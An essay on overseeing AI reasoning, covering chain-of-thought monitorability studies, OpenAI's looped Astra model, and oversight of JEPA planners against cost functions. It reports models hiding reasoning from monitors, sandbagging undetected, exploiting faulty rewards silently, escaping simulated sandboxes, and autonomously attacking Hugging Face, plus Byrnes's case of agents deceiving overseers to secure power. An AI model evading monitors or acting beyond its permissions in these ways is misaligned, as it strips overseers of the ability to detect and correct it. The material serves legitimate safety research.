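A probe can detect a known behaviour even when the model writes no reasoning. For the model that answered immediately, a probe on its activations still achieved an AUROC of 0.91 in maths and 0.94 in question answering. Of the results, this one transfers best to models that predict embeddings. The labelling method transfers too, because it doesn't require anyone to read the model's reasoning. Researchers could show a robot's world model the same scene with and without a misleading cue, such as a sticker on a cup, and label the cases in which the robot's chosen action changes. They could then test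 whether a probe detects the cue's influence using only the run with the sticker.

The evidence on recovering steps transfers much less well. Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT started from models that already predicted words and learned from written solutions, which may be why their vectors are readable. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge this and warn that the logit lens may not work on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining. A video JEPA has no vocabulary for the logit lens to project onto, and training a SIM-CoT decoder for it would require a written step for each vector.

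JEPA-Reasoner lies between the two, because it learns to predict tokens before embeddings. In the first phase, Liu and colleagues use one table of word vectors both for the input and as a temporary output layer, which brings the model's predictions close to the vectors of known words. If an overseer could read the model's reasoning, that first phase might be why.

Researchers could find out by training a second version that predicts embeddings from the start and giving both versions the hint test. If probes worked on both versions but the logit lens worked only on the one that first learned to predict tokens, a JEPA without language training would need labelled probes even for reasoning that a person could easily put into words.

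## Chain-of-thought legibility in deployed language models

Developers use automated monitors to check the reasoning that deployed language models write. A JEPA writes no reasoning, and how much this limits oversight depends on what an overseer can learn from such text. In 2025, leading models' reasoning on hard problems was almost perfectly readable. Monitors have since become less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning.

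### Why hard tasks force a transformer to write

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why written reasoning can expose misbehaviour. Models have to write out their reasoning to complete some long tasks (necessity), and they tend to write it out even when they don't have to (propensity).

Necessity follows from how information moves through a transformer. Each layer passes its result to the next. A layer can also read the states of earlier tokens, but only from the layer below it. A result from the last layer can therefore return to the first layer only if the model writes it as a token, which becomes input for the next pass.

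Suppose ten boxes each contain the number of another box, and a toy model has to start at box 3 and follow the numbers twelve times. The model has four layers, and each layer can open one box. After four boxes, the model has the number 7 and no layers left, so it writes "7" and the next pass starts from there. Twelve boxes take three passes, so the model writes two intermediate numbers and then the answer.

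An overseer who reads those two numbers learns where the chain stood after four and eight boxes but doesn't see the other steps. Real networks can also learn shortcuts that combine several steps in one layer, so the number of layers alone doesn't determine when a model has to write.

A model could also use ordinary words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues expect the text to be readable by default, because pretraining on human writing leads models to use words much as people do. But they concede that a model might write down only the harmless steps, and that some dangerous acts need little reasoning. For example, an agent with the right permissions can delete a company's backups with one command.

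For such acts, a monitor depends on the model's tendency to write out its reasoning even when the task doesn't require it. Models that cheat in training or follow instructions planted by an attacker have often written openly that they are doing so, with phrases such as "Let's sabotage". Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this writing the tasks required.

### Four threats to readable reasoning

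Korbak and colleagues name four developments that could make written reasoning less useful:

- More reinforcement learning. Training that rewards only correct answers gives a model no incentive to keep its reasoning in ordinary English, and earlier experiments found that models can drift away from it.
- Direct supervision. If developers reward reasoning for being short or inoffensive, a model may learn to write what scores well, whatever it actually computes.
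- Indirect pressure. The same weights usually produce the reasoning and the answer, so training answers to look good may make the reasoning look good too.
- New architectures. A model that reasons in vectors may not need to write any of its steps.

OpenAI accidentally graded some models' chains of thought during training. The company investigated and concluded that this probably had little effect on monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found the evidence mostly reassuring. The evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern that the reviewer would otherwise have had about the incident.

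### Scores for legibility and coverage

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model give each reasoning trace two scores from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could follow the text without help. Coverage is whether the text contains all the steps that person would need to reach the answer. The instructions to the rater include examples for a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4, where the final answer is always 5:

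| Reasoning text | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names the Pythagorean theorem and shows every step | 4 | 4 |
| Gives the same reasoning in German, for a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| Shows all the arithmetic but doesn't name the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" | 4 | 2 |
| Random letters | 0 | 0 |
| Shows every step, then rejects the result and calculates 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

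The last example gets full marks because it includes all the necessary steps, even though the text ends with a different number from the answer. The scores therefore don't measure faithfulness, which Emmons and colleagues say nobody can measure directly.

To test the rater, they damaged good reasoning traces. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language lowered the legibility score, and deleting steps lowered the coverage score. They then scored five models on difficult science, maths and puzzle benchmarks, using only correct answers so that confused reasoning on failed problems would not lower the scores. The results are percentages of the maximum:

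| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 95.3 |

Qwen3's coverage score is equivalent to losing one point on about one in five answers. It sometimes appeared to guess a crucial step and hide the guess. DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the rater and also had the best coverage score, but a second rater, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave similar scores.

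These scores are high, but they cover only ordinary problem solving by models from 2025. The tasks gave the models no reason to conceal anything, and Emmons and colleagues recommend separate tests for models that try to evade a monitor. They also advise against using the scores as a training target, because a model could learn to get high scores from the rater without becoming easier to monitor.

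### What readable reasoning can leave out

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, tested models on questions that included hints. When a hint changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it 39 percent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25 percent. DeepSeek-R1 could therefore write reasoning that scores nearly perfectly on Emmons and colleagues' measure and still leave out most of the hints it used. Both models are now old. Because following a hint takes little reasoning, the results are evidence about models' propensity to write out their reasoning, not about whether they need to.

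An overseer mainly needs to know whether a monitor catches misbehaviour. For this, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, use a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = share of bad cases flagged × share of good cases left alone

A monitor that flags 90 percent of bad cases and leaves 95 percent of good ones alone scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half the cases at random scores 0.25. According to OpenAI's summary of this work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

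In October 2026, Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, showed how ordinary training can undermine such a monitor. They trained two versions of each of three open models. One version received a reward that matched the task, and the other received a faulty reward. A monitor read the task and the model's reasoning, but not its answer, and judged whether the model was pursuing a different goal. The scores below are g-mean² for identifying which reward a model had trained on, averaged over the three models:

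| Task | What the faulty reward favoured | Answers that exploited it | Monitor's score | Score after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Rate two equally good responses | Preferring the one by Gemini | 98% | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Write a program | Passing some tests but not all | 62% | 0.17 | 0.82 |

The monitor flagged only 18 percent of the answers that exploited the faulty reward. Its average score of 0.17 is lower than a coin toss would get, but only because it rarely flagged any answer, good or bad. In the first task, models wrote about staying within the word limit and then produced answers up to three times that limit. A stronger monitor raised the average score by only 0.12, because much of the reasoning contained no sign of the faulty goal.

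The text could still influence the answer. It did not mention length, but it listed many topics to cover, which leads to a long answer. When Yan and Hewitt gave this reasoning to an untrained model, the model exceeded the word limit about as often as it did with reasoning that stated the faulty goal outright. A chain of thought can therefore be part of the computation and still contain little that a monitor would flag.

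Their remedy starts from the developer's own training records:

1. Train the model as usual and save its answers along with their rewards.
2. Show a language model the five questions with the most varied rewards, and have it propose eight descriptions of what the reward favours.
3. Keep the description that most increases an untrained model's reward when added to the prompt.
4. Restart training with the description in half of the prompts, but train the model to produce the resulting text without it.

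After this training, models wrote sentences such as "We need to produce buggy solution", and the monitor's average score rose to 0.59. The training did not require anyone to know the fault in advance, but it also caused more false alarms, especially for correctly trained models in the rating task.

The first two tasks need little reasoning, so models could exploit the reward without writing about it. A monitor that saw the answers could also have counted the words. The results are more worrying for goals that a simple check of the output can't reveal, such as a preference for one company's models.

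*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail. The text may lack the information, the text may contain it in a form that is hard to understand, or the monitor may make the wrong prediction even when the text states it clearly. Yan and Hewitt's word-limit task is mostly an example of the first, which no improvement to the monitor can fix. *Monitorability Is Trainable* also reports that training models explicitly for monitorability improved it, even in models where it had already declined. It is unclear whether such gains survive further training or deliberate evasion.

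### Recurrent depth in OpenAI's Astra

On September 1, 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with "recurrent depth", a design also called a looped transformer. In such a model, the vectors pass through some layers several times before the model writes a token. This makes the computation for each token deeper without adding weights.

If the toy model runs its four layers twice, it can open eight boxes per pass instead of four. Coconut, the latent-reasoning method described earlier, goes further, because it feeds the final vector back to the first layer as the next input. The table shows how many intermediate numbers each design would have to write:

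| Design | Following 12 boxes | Following 100 boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Four layers, run once | 2 | 24 |
| Four layers, run twice | 1 | 12 |
| Four layers, run three times | 0 | 8 |
| Four layers, with the final vector fed back | 0 | 0 |

Recurrent depth, in which a model loops a fixed number of times, lets the model do more computation between tokens. The amount is still limited, so the model must write out intermediate steps when a task is long enough. Feeding the vector back as input removes that limit. Recurrent depth can still matter for oversight, because some harmful plans may be short enough to fit within the larger limit.

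The initial report relied on an anonymous source. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, promised more details later. He expected monitoring to become harder, but for reasons unrelated to the architecture. Hashim adds that Pachocki put Astra's depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023.

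Every transformer computes in vectors between tokens. Looping extends this computation, but Astra still writes a chain of thought. Some press coverage went beyond this. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts*, wrote that Astra does more thinking beyond human oversight, and Kahn wrote that part of its chain of thought is not in natural language.

Researchers were alarmed mainly about the precedent. Several told Kahn that other companies might copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper with Korbak and colleagues, which suggested that developers who adopt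 an architecture without monitorable reasoning should document the decision when they deploy the model.

On a calmer reading, Astra is still far from reasoning without words. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a forum review from September 2026, accepts that the model uses only a little recurrence. The reviewer warns that exaggerated reports could start a race if competitors believe that OpenAI has already given up on readable reasoning.

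Pachocki's figure only partly supports the less worrying interpretation. It gives an upper limit on the number of layers a vector passes through, but a better-trained model may do more in each layer. Measuring what a model can do without writing out its reasoning is a more direct test.

### Measurements of Astra and later models

In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra, which *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes at length, reported a decline.

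One test measured controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about what its reasoning may contain. High controllability is a bad sign for monitoring, because a model that can leave out a topic on request might also leave out evidence of misbehaviour. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instructions 60.9 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7 percent.

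When Astra was told that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it sometimes wrote disproportionately less of it while doing something prohibited, and so evaded monitors that saw only the reasoning. When told to perform badly on a test without being noticed, it evaded even monitors designed to detect this. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch such behaviour if the model did it without being told to.

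Monitors with access to both reasoning and actions still worked well. In one test, Astra had to solve a separate maths problem undetected, and a monitor that checked for unrelated maths caught it every time. OpenAI took this to mean that Astra can't hide reasoning it needs, so the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that don't require written reasoning.

The reviewer disagrees, arguing that a model could write useful, innocent-looking notes and leave out only their purpose. The reviewer compares it to a revolutionary whose notebook the secret police can read, but who can still write down train schedules and the price of eggs, which help with the plot without revealing it. The maths test doesn't rule out such notes, because the monitor knew it was looking for maths.

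In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for models from several developers. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the findings for a general audience, and 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives several figures from them.

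Without writing any steps, Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. When AISI first tested Astra in September, it warned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

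In another test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can access, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The model refused in 64 percent of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of the total. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex actions.

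### Why monitorability is declining

OpenAI attributes Astra's lower monitorability to greater intelligence, not to recurrent depth or direct pressure on the reasoning. The reviewer doubts this is the whole explanation. The decline was larger than earlier trends predicted and was concentrated in tests where the reasoning could incriminate the model, such as tests of destructive actions. Neither observation identifies the cause, because a more capable model might be better at recognising when its reasoning could count against it.

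In November, OpenAI published a broader study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). It found that models that predict text better, as measured by lower perplexity, can do more without writing out a chain of thought. Some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call these measures imperfect proxies, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

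The perplexity result matters for the comparison with JEPAs because a model that predicts tokens can become harder to oversee while its training target and output format stay the same. Next-token prediction makes the model's output readable, but as the model gets better at it, it needs to write fewer intermediate steps.

### Should developers keep reasoning readable?

The main argument for readable reasoning is that, unlike a probe, it can show an overseer things nobody thought to look for. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct the attack.

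The best reply is that readable text can create false confidence. Yan and Hewitt's models wrote about obeying a word limit they were about to break, so a reader who trusted the text would have judged their compliance less accurately than one who checked only the answers. Defenders can answer that nobody has to rely on the text alone. OpenAI's monitors for Astra read the reasoning and the actions together, and a contradiction between the two can be a warning sign.

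Some people argue that training on outputs, the indirect pressure that Korbak and colleagues describe, may distort latent reasoning less than written reasoning. A latent vector contains no words, so a habit of choosing harmless-looking words cannot directly affect it. A probe might then find a bad intention that the written reasoning would have left out. Ferreira and colleagues' question-answering results offer some support, because a probe on latent reasoning beat the monitors of written reasoning, but that probe did much worse on new questions.

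However, training on outputs also shapes the vectors, and nothing in that training keeps them easy to probe. Vectors lack the link to ordinary language that makes written reasoning readable by default.

Developers can also reduce the distortion while keeping the text, for example by using separate networks for the reasoning and the answer. To test the argument, researchers could repeat Yan and Hewitt's experiment with a model that reasons in vectors and compare probes on those vectors with monitors of the written version. If the probes detected the faulty reward more often on tasks outside their training data, this would be good evidence for the latent side.

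### What a JEPA lacks without written reasoning

An overseer of a JEPA can't search its reasoning for an unexpected plan. Suppose a warehouse robot has started taking a longer route. A language model that controls the robot might write "avoid aisle 4, the camera there flags collisions", and a monitor could catch the plan even if nobody had thought of camera avoidance. An overseer who relied on probes would have to suspect camera avoidance before testing for it.

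A JEPA also has no equivalent of necessity, because it can make a prediction of any length without expressing an intermediate result in a fixed vocabulary. When it predicts several steps ahead, it can feed each predicted embedding back in as input, much as Coconut does with its vectors. A decoder could turn those embeddings into pictures or sentences, but the model would not depend on the decoder's output, so that output could omit the information that matters.

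Written reasoning is only one source of evidence, though. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability in terms of everything an overseer can examine, including actions and outputs. The robot's movements remain visible, and probes can check its embeddings for known dangers. Without good probes, the overseer has only the robot's actions to examine, like the monitor in AISI's sandbox test. That monitor caught nearly all of the most complex escapes but missed many simpler ones.

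A JEPA's disadvantage is greatest on tasks that still require a language model to write at length. On short tasks, a language model may write nothing useful, and its overseer then needs probes too, as a JEPA's overseer does. The range of such tasks was considerably wider for Astra than for the models AISI tested earlier. A JEPA also has no written explanation that could falsely reassure its overseer.

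## Whether planning against a cost function makes an agent easier to oversee

A JEPA produces no written reasoning, but a designer can specify what a JEPA-based agent should minimise. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes an agent that uses a world model to predict the results of possible actions, scores them with a cost function, and carries out the plan with the lowest cost. A designer can then add a safety rule as another term in the cost function. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, says that LeCun's paper and public statements present this design as a path to "controllable and steerable" AI.

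LeCun has since left Meta to build world models at a startup called AMI, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). In a September 2026 keynote, which Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* gives in Chinese, he again called for systems that learn from video and sensors, predict the consequences of actions and plan. He also said that a language model does no reasoning while it computes a single token. Astra's success on hard maths problems without written steps is evidence against this claim, but the case for planning doesn't depend on it.

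### Fixed and learned costs

LeCun's cost module gives a single number for each current or predicted state s:

C(s) = intrinsic cost(s) + critic(s)

Engineers write the intrinsic cost, and training can't change it. It measures immediate harm, such as extreme heat or a nearly empty battery. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also includes violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints, and safety rules would be written as such constraints. The critic is a learned network that predicts future intrinsic costs from past experience. For example, if a robot often runs out of power after leaving its charger at 20 percent, the critic may learn to assign a high cost to leaving at that level.

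The configurator, the module that prepares the agent for each task, may adjust the intrinsic cost, so an overseer would have to check the configurator too. Some of the intrinsic cost terms that LeCun suggests also need a learned component. For example, to lower the cost when people nearby are joyful, the agent needs a network that recognises joy. Engineers have to train that network, though they can freeze it afterwards.

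### How V-JEPA 2-AC plans

V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot world model built on V-JEPA 2, implements part of this proposal. Its cost measures only the distance to a goal, without a critic or any safety terms. A person supplies a photograph of the desired result, and Assran and colleagues plan each movement as follows:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal image into embeddings z and z_g. Each consists of 16 × 16 vectors of 1,408 numbers.
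2. Software draws random action sequences. An action is seven numbers that describe the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening.
3. For each sequence a₁, …, a_T, the predictor P computes the embedding that should follow the first action, takes it as input for the second, and so on.
4. Software scores the last predicted embedding, where s is the gripper's current state:

cost = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

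5. Software keeps the cheapest sequences and shifts the random distribution towards them.
6. After several rounds of steps 2 to 5, the robot carries out the first action of the distribution's average. The camera then takes a new image and planning starts again.

Because step 6 averages the lowest-cost plans, the robot may carry out a plan that the software never scored. If half of those plans pass a glass on the left and half pass it on the right, their average goes through the glass. An overseer should have the software score and record the average as well.

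Assran and colleagues tested the model on robot arms in two labs that do not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates demonstrations and does not plan. Each model had ten trials per task in each lab:

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
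| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

For the last two tasks, people also supplied photographs of two intermediate goals. This helps an overseer see each goal before the robot pursues it. But the researchers had to try several camera positions by hand, because the model infers from the image which way the gripper will move. In one test, the cost was lowest for a movement of about 5 centimetres, although the correct movement was 10 centimetres.

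The researchers also used the same planning method with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Cosmos took four minutes to plan each action, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds even though it evaluated ten times as many candidates. In the lab where they compared the two, V-JEPA 2-AC placed the cup in 80 percent of trials and Cosmos in none. Planning against a cost function therefore doesn't require a model that predicts embeddings, but predicting embeddings can make it much faster.

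### Two plans with the same cost

Suppose a robot has to move a cup to the 10-centimetre mark on a table without disturbing a glass. In a toy embedding, the first number is the cup's position and the second is 1 if the glass is standing and 0 if it has fallen. The goal is (10, 1).

Plan A leaves the cup one centimetre short, at (9, 1). Plan B puts the cup in exactly the right place but knocks over the glass, which gives (10, 0). Both plans have a cost of 1, which correctly shows that neither reaches the goal but does not distinguish a small gap from a broken glass.

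A real embedding has no coordinate labelled "glass", but V-JEPA 2-AC's cost is a sum over 16 × 16 image positions. Software could draw the cost at each position as a map. Plan A's cost should appear around the cup and plan B's around the glass, though the map may be blurred because V-JEPA 2's vectors don't have to describe their own patches.

V-JEPA 2-AC's cost also leaves out everything that happens before the final state. A plan that swings the gripper past someone's face gets the same cost as one that keeps clear, if both end in the same place. In slides for an April talk, LeCun (2022) instead puts a cost on every predicted state. That would penalize the dangerous swing, provided the predicted states include the person.

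An encoder may leave out the glass. In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, researchers at NVIDIA added moving objects that had no effect on the tasks, such as two grey boxes larger than the objects the robot had to handle. Linear probes recovered the state of the robot and the relevant objects with an average R² of 0.80, but their R² for the irrelevant objects was 0.00. For a comparison model based on image reconstruction, the figures were 0.78 and 0.73. The NVIDIA paper presents this as an advantage, since the model doesn't waste capacity on distractions. But a glass that nobody touches in the training videos is also irrelevant to the tasks they show. If the encoder drops it, the predicted embeddings for plans A and B differ only in where the cup ends up, and the cost function then gives B the lower value.

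### What an overseer could inspect

A planner of this kind produces several things that a language model does not produce by default:

| Item | Form in V-JEPA 2-AC | What a person needs to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate plans | Gripper movements | A drawing of each path |
| Predicted states | 360,448 numbers each | Probes for known properties, or a decoder and a check on what it adds |
| Total cost | One number per plan | The costs of other plans, for comparison |
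| Cost by image position | 256 numbers per plan | A map, and evidence that each vector describes its own patch |
| Prediction error | Distance between the predicted and actual embeddings after a movement | The usual size of the error |

V-JEPA 2-AC chooses actions based on their costs, so a record of the costs accurately reflects the basis for each choice, although people can't read most of the computation that produced them. A language model can also list and rate alternatives if someone asks, but its next action may not follow from the ratings.

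This helps in assessing a commercial claim reported in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026). Nabla, a medical AI company that works with AMI, argues that such systems have a traceable internal state and give regulators a clear audit trail. An investigator could replay a recorded decision and find out which plan had the lowest cost. But Tran notes that a JEPA's output becomes legible only when it is attached to a task. The record alone would not show in medical terms why one treatment had a lower cost than another.

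An overseer would also have far too many candidates to read. In the comparison with Cosmos, V-JEPA 2-AC scored 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, or 8,000 for every movement. The overseer would need software to pick out the suspicious ones, and would have to specify what it should look for.

### Interpretability tests on LeWAM

*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) combines a world model and a policy in one JEPA with about 17 million parameters. (NVIDIA has a separate model with the same name.) The policy is learned and proposes actions directly. To plan, LeWAM samples several action sequences from the policy, adjusts each one to lower its predicted distance from the goal, and picks the one with the smallest predicted distance.

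Fu and colleagues trained linear probes on LeWAM and on LeWorldModel, which learns to predict states but not actions. The scores are R²:

| Simulated task | Objects, LeWorldModel | Objects, LeWAM | Robot, LeWorldModel | Robot, LeWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Move a cube | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Use a drawer, window and buttons | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
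| Solve a button puzzle | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

Learning to predict actions made the robot's own state easier to read in all four tasks, but made the objects' state slightly harder to read on average. An overseer who wants to prevent broken glasses needs to read the objects' state. Good probe scores again did not predict good planning. In the puzzle, the objects' state was easier to read in LeWorldModel than in LeWAM, but LeWorldModel reached only 10 percent of the nearest goals, while LeWAM reached 74 percent.

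The researchers also decoded predicted states into images. LeWAM's images showed the arm, gripper and objects more clearly in three of the tasks, but each model had its own decoder and training schedule, so the world model may not account for the whole difference.

Another experiment tested whether the policy represents alternative routes. Half of the demonstrations went through an upper door and half through a lower one. LeWAM's policy used both doors, while a version trained to output a single best guess mostly used the lower door and sometimes hit a wall. An overseer can therefore find both routes by sampling LeWAM's policy repeatedly, but not from a single prediction.

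The most important result for LeCun's argument concerns how much the cost contributes. Fu and colleagues compared planning with simply carrying out the policy's first proposal:

| Task | Policy alone | With planning |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | 82.7% | 97.3% |
| Move a cube | 99.3% | 100% |
| Use a drawer, window and buttons | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| Solve a button puzzle | 76.0% | 80.7% |

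Most of the competence came from the policy, which learned it from recorded behaviour. Even with a safety term in the cost, the planner could only choose among the policy's proposals and adjust them a little. If every proposal knocked over the glass, the final plan would probably knock it over too. LeWAM did not plan on the physical robots, so no cost applied to its actions there.

The 2022 slides on LeCun's design describe using the results of planning to train a policy that can then act without planning. This saves time, but the overseer no longer has candidate plans and their costs to inspect.

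### Byrnes's criticism

Byrnes argues that LeCun's paper doesn't solve the hardest problem, which is deciding what the intrinsic cost should include. Some of the suggested terms could make an agent harder to control. If the cost rises when the battery is low, and people might refuse to recharge it, a capable agent could lower its expected cost by securing its own power supply or deceiving the people in charge. Costs for pain or boredom would create similar incentives.

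LeCun also suggests social terms, such as a low cost when people are happy or praise the agent. Byrnes works out one way to build them:

1. People watch videos recorded by the robot and rate, for example, how joyful the humans in them are.
2. Engineers train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings.
3. They freeze the network and add it to the intrinsic cost.

An agent could then get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and drugging them until they praised it constantly. The raters never saw anything like this, so nobody knows how the network would score it. The critic has the same weakness, because it has to estimate the cost of plans unlike any in its training data.

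Planning makes both problems worse, because a planner searches for the lowest cost, and that cost may be low only because of a scoring error. In Byrnes's example, an agent edits videos of happy people until some odd texture makes the frozen network give an absurdly good score. Byrnes concludes that researchers should solve this problem before building the rest of the architecture.

V-JEPA 2-AC searches only over small movements of a gripper, but NVIDIA's experiments suggest that planners exploit errors even at this scale. When the planner searched freely over actions, every model's success rate fell to between 3 and 8 percent. When it searched only over actions that the policy might produce, NVIDIA's model did slightly better on average than the policy alone. The NVIDIA paper concludes that the free search had exploited errors in the world model. The search also used only 64 samples in each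 of three rounds, so it may sometimes have failed to find a good plan.

Byrnes considers a penalty for unfamiliar plans but expects it to stop an agent from inventing anything. LeWAM's planner includes a mild penalty of this kind, which keeps plans close to the policy's proposals. Losing the ability to invent is acceptable for a robot that stacks boxes, but it would defeat the purpose of an agent meant to do original research.

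### Interpreting only what passes between modules

One commenter on Byrnes's post objected that LeCun's cost module receives the world model's embeddings, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might reduce the frozen network's errors but would make labelling harder. People can rate a video of someone who feels physically well but is distressed, whereas they can't easily tell whether an embedding emphasises the physical wellbeing or the distress.

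Byrnes also asked how a fixed cost could work with embeddings that keep changing as the world model learns. Suppose the cost penalises a coordinate that measures how close the gripper is to a hand. Since training may determine an embedding only up to a rotation, that coordinate could later mix the distance with the lighting, and the same cost would then penalise something else. V-JEPA 2-AC avoids this by freezing its encoder, which also prevents the encoder from learning from new experience.

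Another commenter proposed training separate networks to translate the world model's states into text. An overseer might then need to interpret only the states that pass between modules, not the much larger networks that produce them. The commenter also suggested updating the world model rarely, perhaps every five years, so that the translations and people's understanding could keep up.

This could make the task much smaller. A LeWAM state has only 192 numbers, and the cost can't depend on anything those numbers don't encode. An overseer could also check the predictions without knowing how the world model works, by comparing each predicted state with what the camera records afterwards. But that comparison comes after the action, when the glass may already be broken. The translation may also leave out or invent details, as the tests of text decoders showed.

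Byrnes sees some value in separate modules too, because developers know where the world model and the critic are each stored, what each does and how each learns, even if they can't interpret the numbers inside them. Byrnes adds in a footnote that if researchers could interpret the critic well enough, they could compare the agent's motivations directly with the designers' intentions.

A third commenter warned that such labels can mislead, because the critic and the part that proposes actions may each develop their own model of the world. The boundaries can also blur, as in LeWAM, where the policy and world model have separate weights but share an encoder and exchange information through attention. Byrnes answered that the main danger doesn't depend on mislabelled modules, because a planner, a critic and a world model could all work as intended and still produce a harmful plan.

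### A readable rule over unreadable inputs

"Keep the gripper at least 10 centimetres from any hand" is a readable rule. As a cost, it might be

total cost = distance to goal + λ × max(0, 10 − d)

where d is the gripper's distance from the nearest hand in centimetres and λ sets the strength of the rule. If a plan brings the gripper within 4 centimetres and λ is 2, the rule adds 12. The robot will still choose that plan if every safer one ends more than 12 units farther from the goal. A rule written as a cost is a price, so designers who want a prohibition have to reject such plans outright.

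The planner also has to get a value for d from a predicted embedding, for example through a probe. The rule then works only if the encoder represents the hand, the predictor correctly predicts its movement and the probe reads the result accurately. An encoder trained on an agent's own goal-directed behaviour might not even represent the hand in a form the probe can read.

Searching through many plans magnifies small errors. Suppose 1,000 of the candidates come too close to a hand and would be the cheapest if the rule did not exist. The probe recognises 99.9 percent of such plans, and its errors are independent. The chance that it misses at least one is

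1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A planner that picks the candidate with the lowest cost would then choose a dangerous plan 63 percent of the time, although the probe looks nearly perfect in ordinary tests. V-JEPA 2-AC averages its best candidates, so a single error would matter less, but a group of similar errors could still skew the average.

A rule for judging success can be flawed even when its measurements are perfect. In LeWAM's cube task, the simulator originally counted an episode as a success if the cube was within 4 centimetres of its target. Fu and colleagues found that a robot that did nothing passed 42.7 percent of the time, because the cube often started close enough. Requiring the gripper to be in the right place as well cut this to 2.7 percent. They could find the flaw because they could read both the rule and its inputs.

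LeCun's best answer is that some important rules don't need embeddings. In his 2022 paper, he suggests costs for excessive force, dangerous temperatures and high power consumption, which sensors can measure directly. Software can also work out the gripper's path by adding the planned changes to its current position, and reject any path that enters a forbidden area. V-JEPA 2-AC already limits each movement to about 13 centimetres, because its training data contains few larger ones. Rules like these apply to every plan, whereas training a language model to follow a rule doesn't guarantee that it always will. Engineers can also change these rules without retraining the model.

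This answer works for the robot's own movements but not for the glass or the hand, whose positions the software can't calculate from the planned actions. The advantage also doesn't come from predicting embeddings, because developers can put the same checks between a language model and the robot it controls, or use a planner with a model that predicts pixels.

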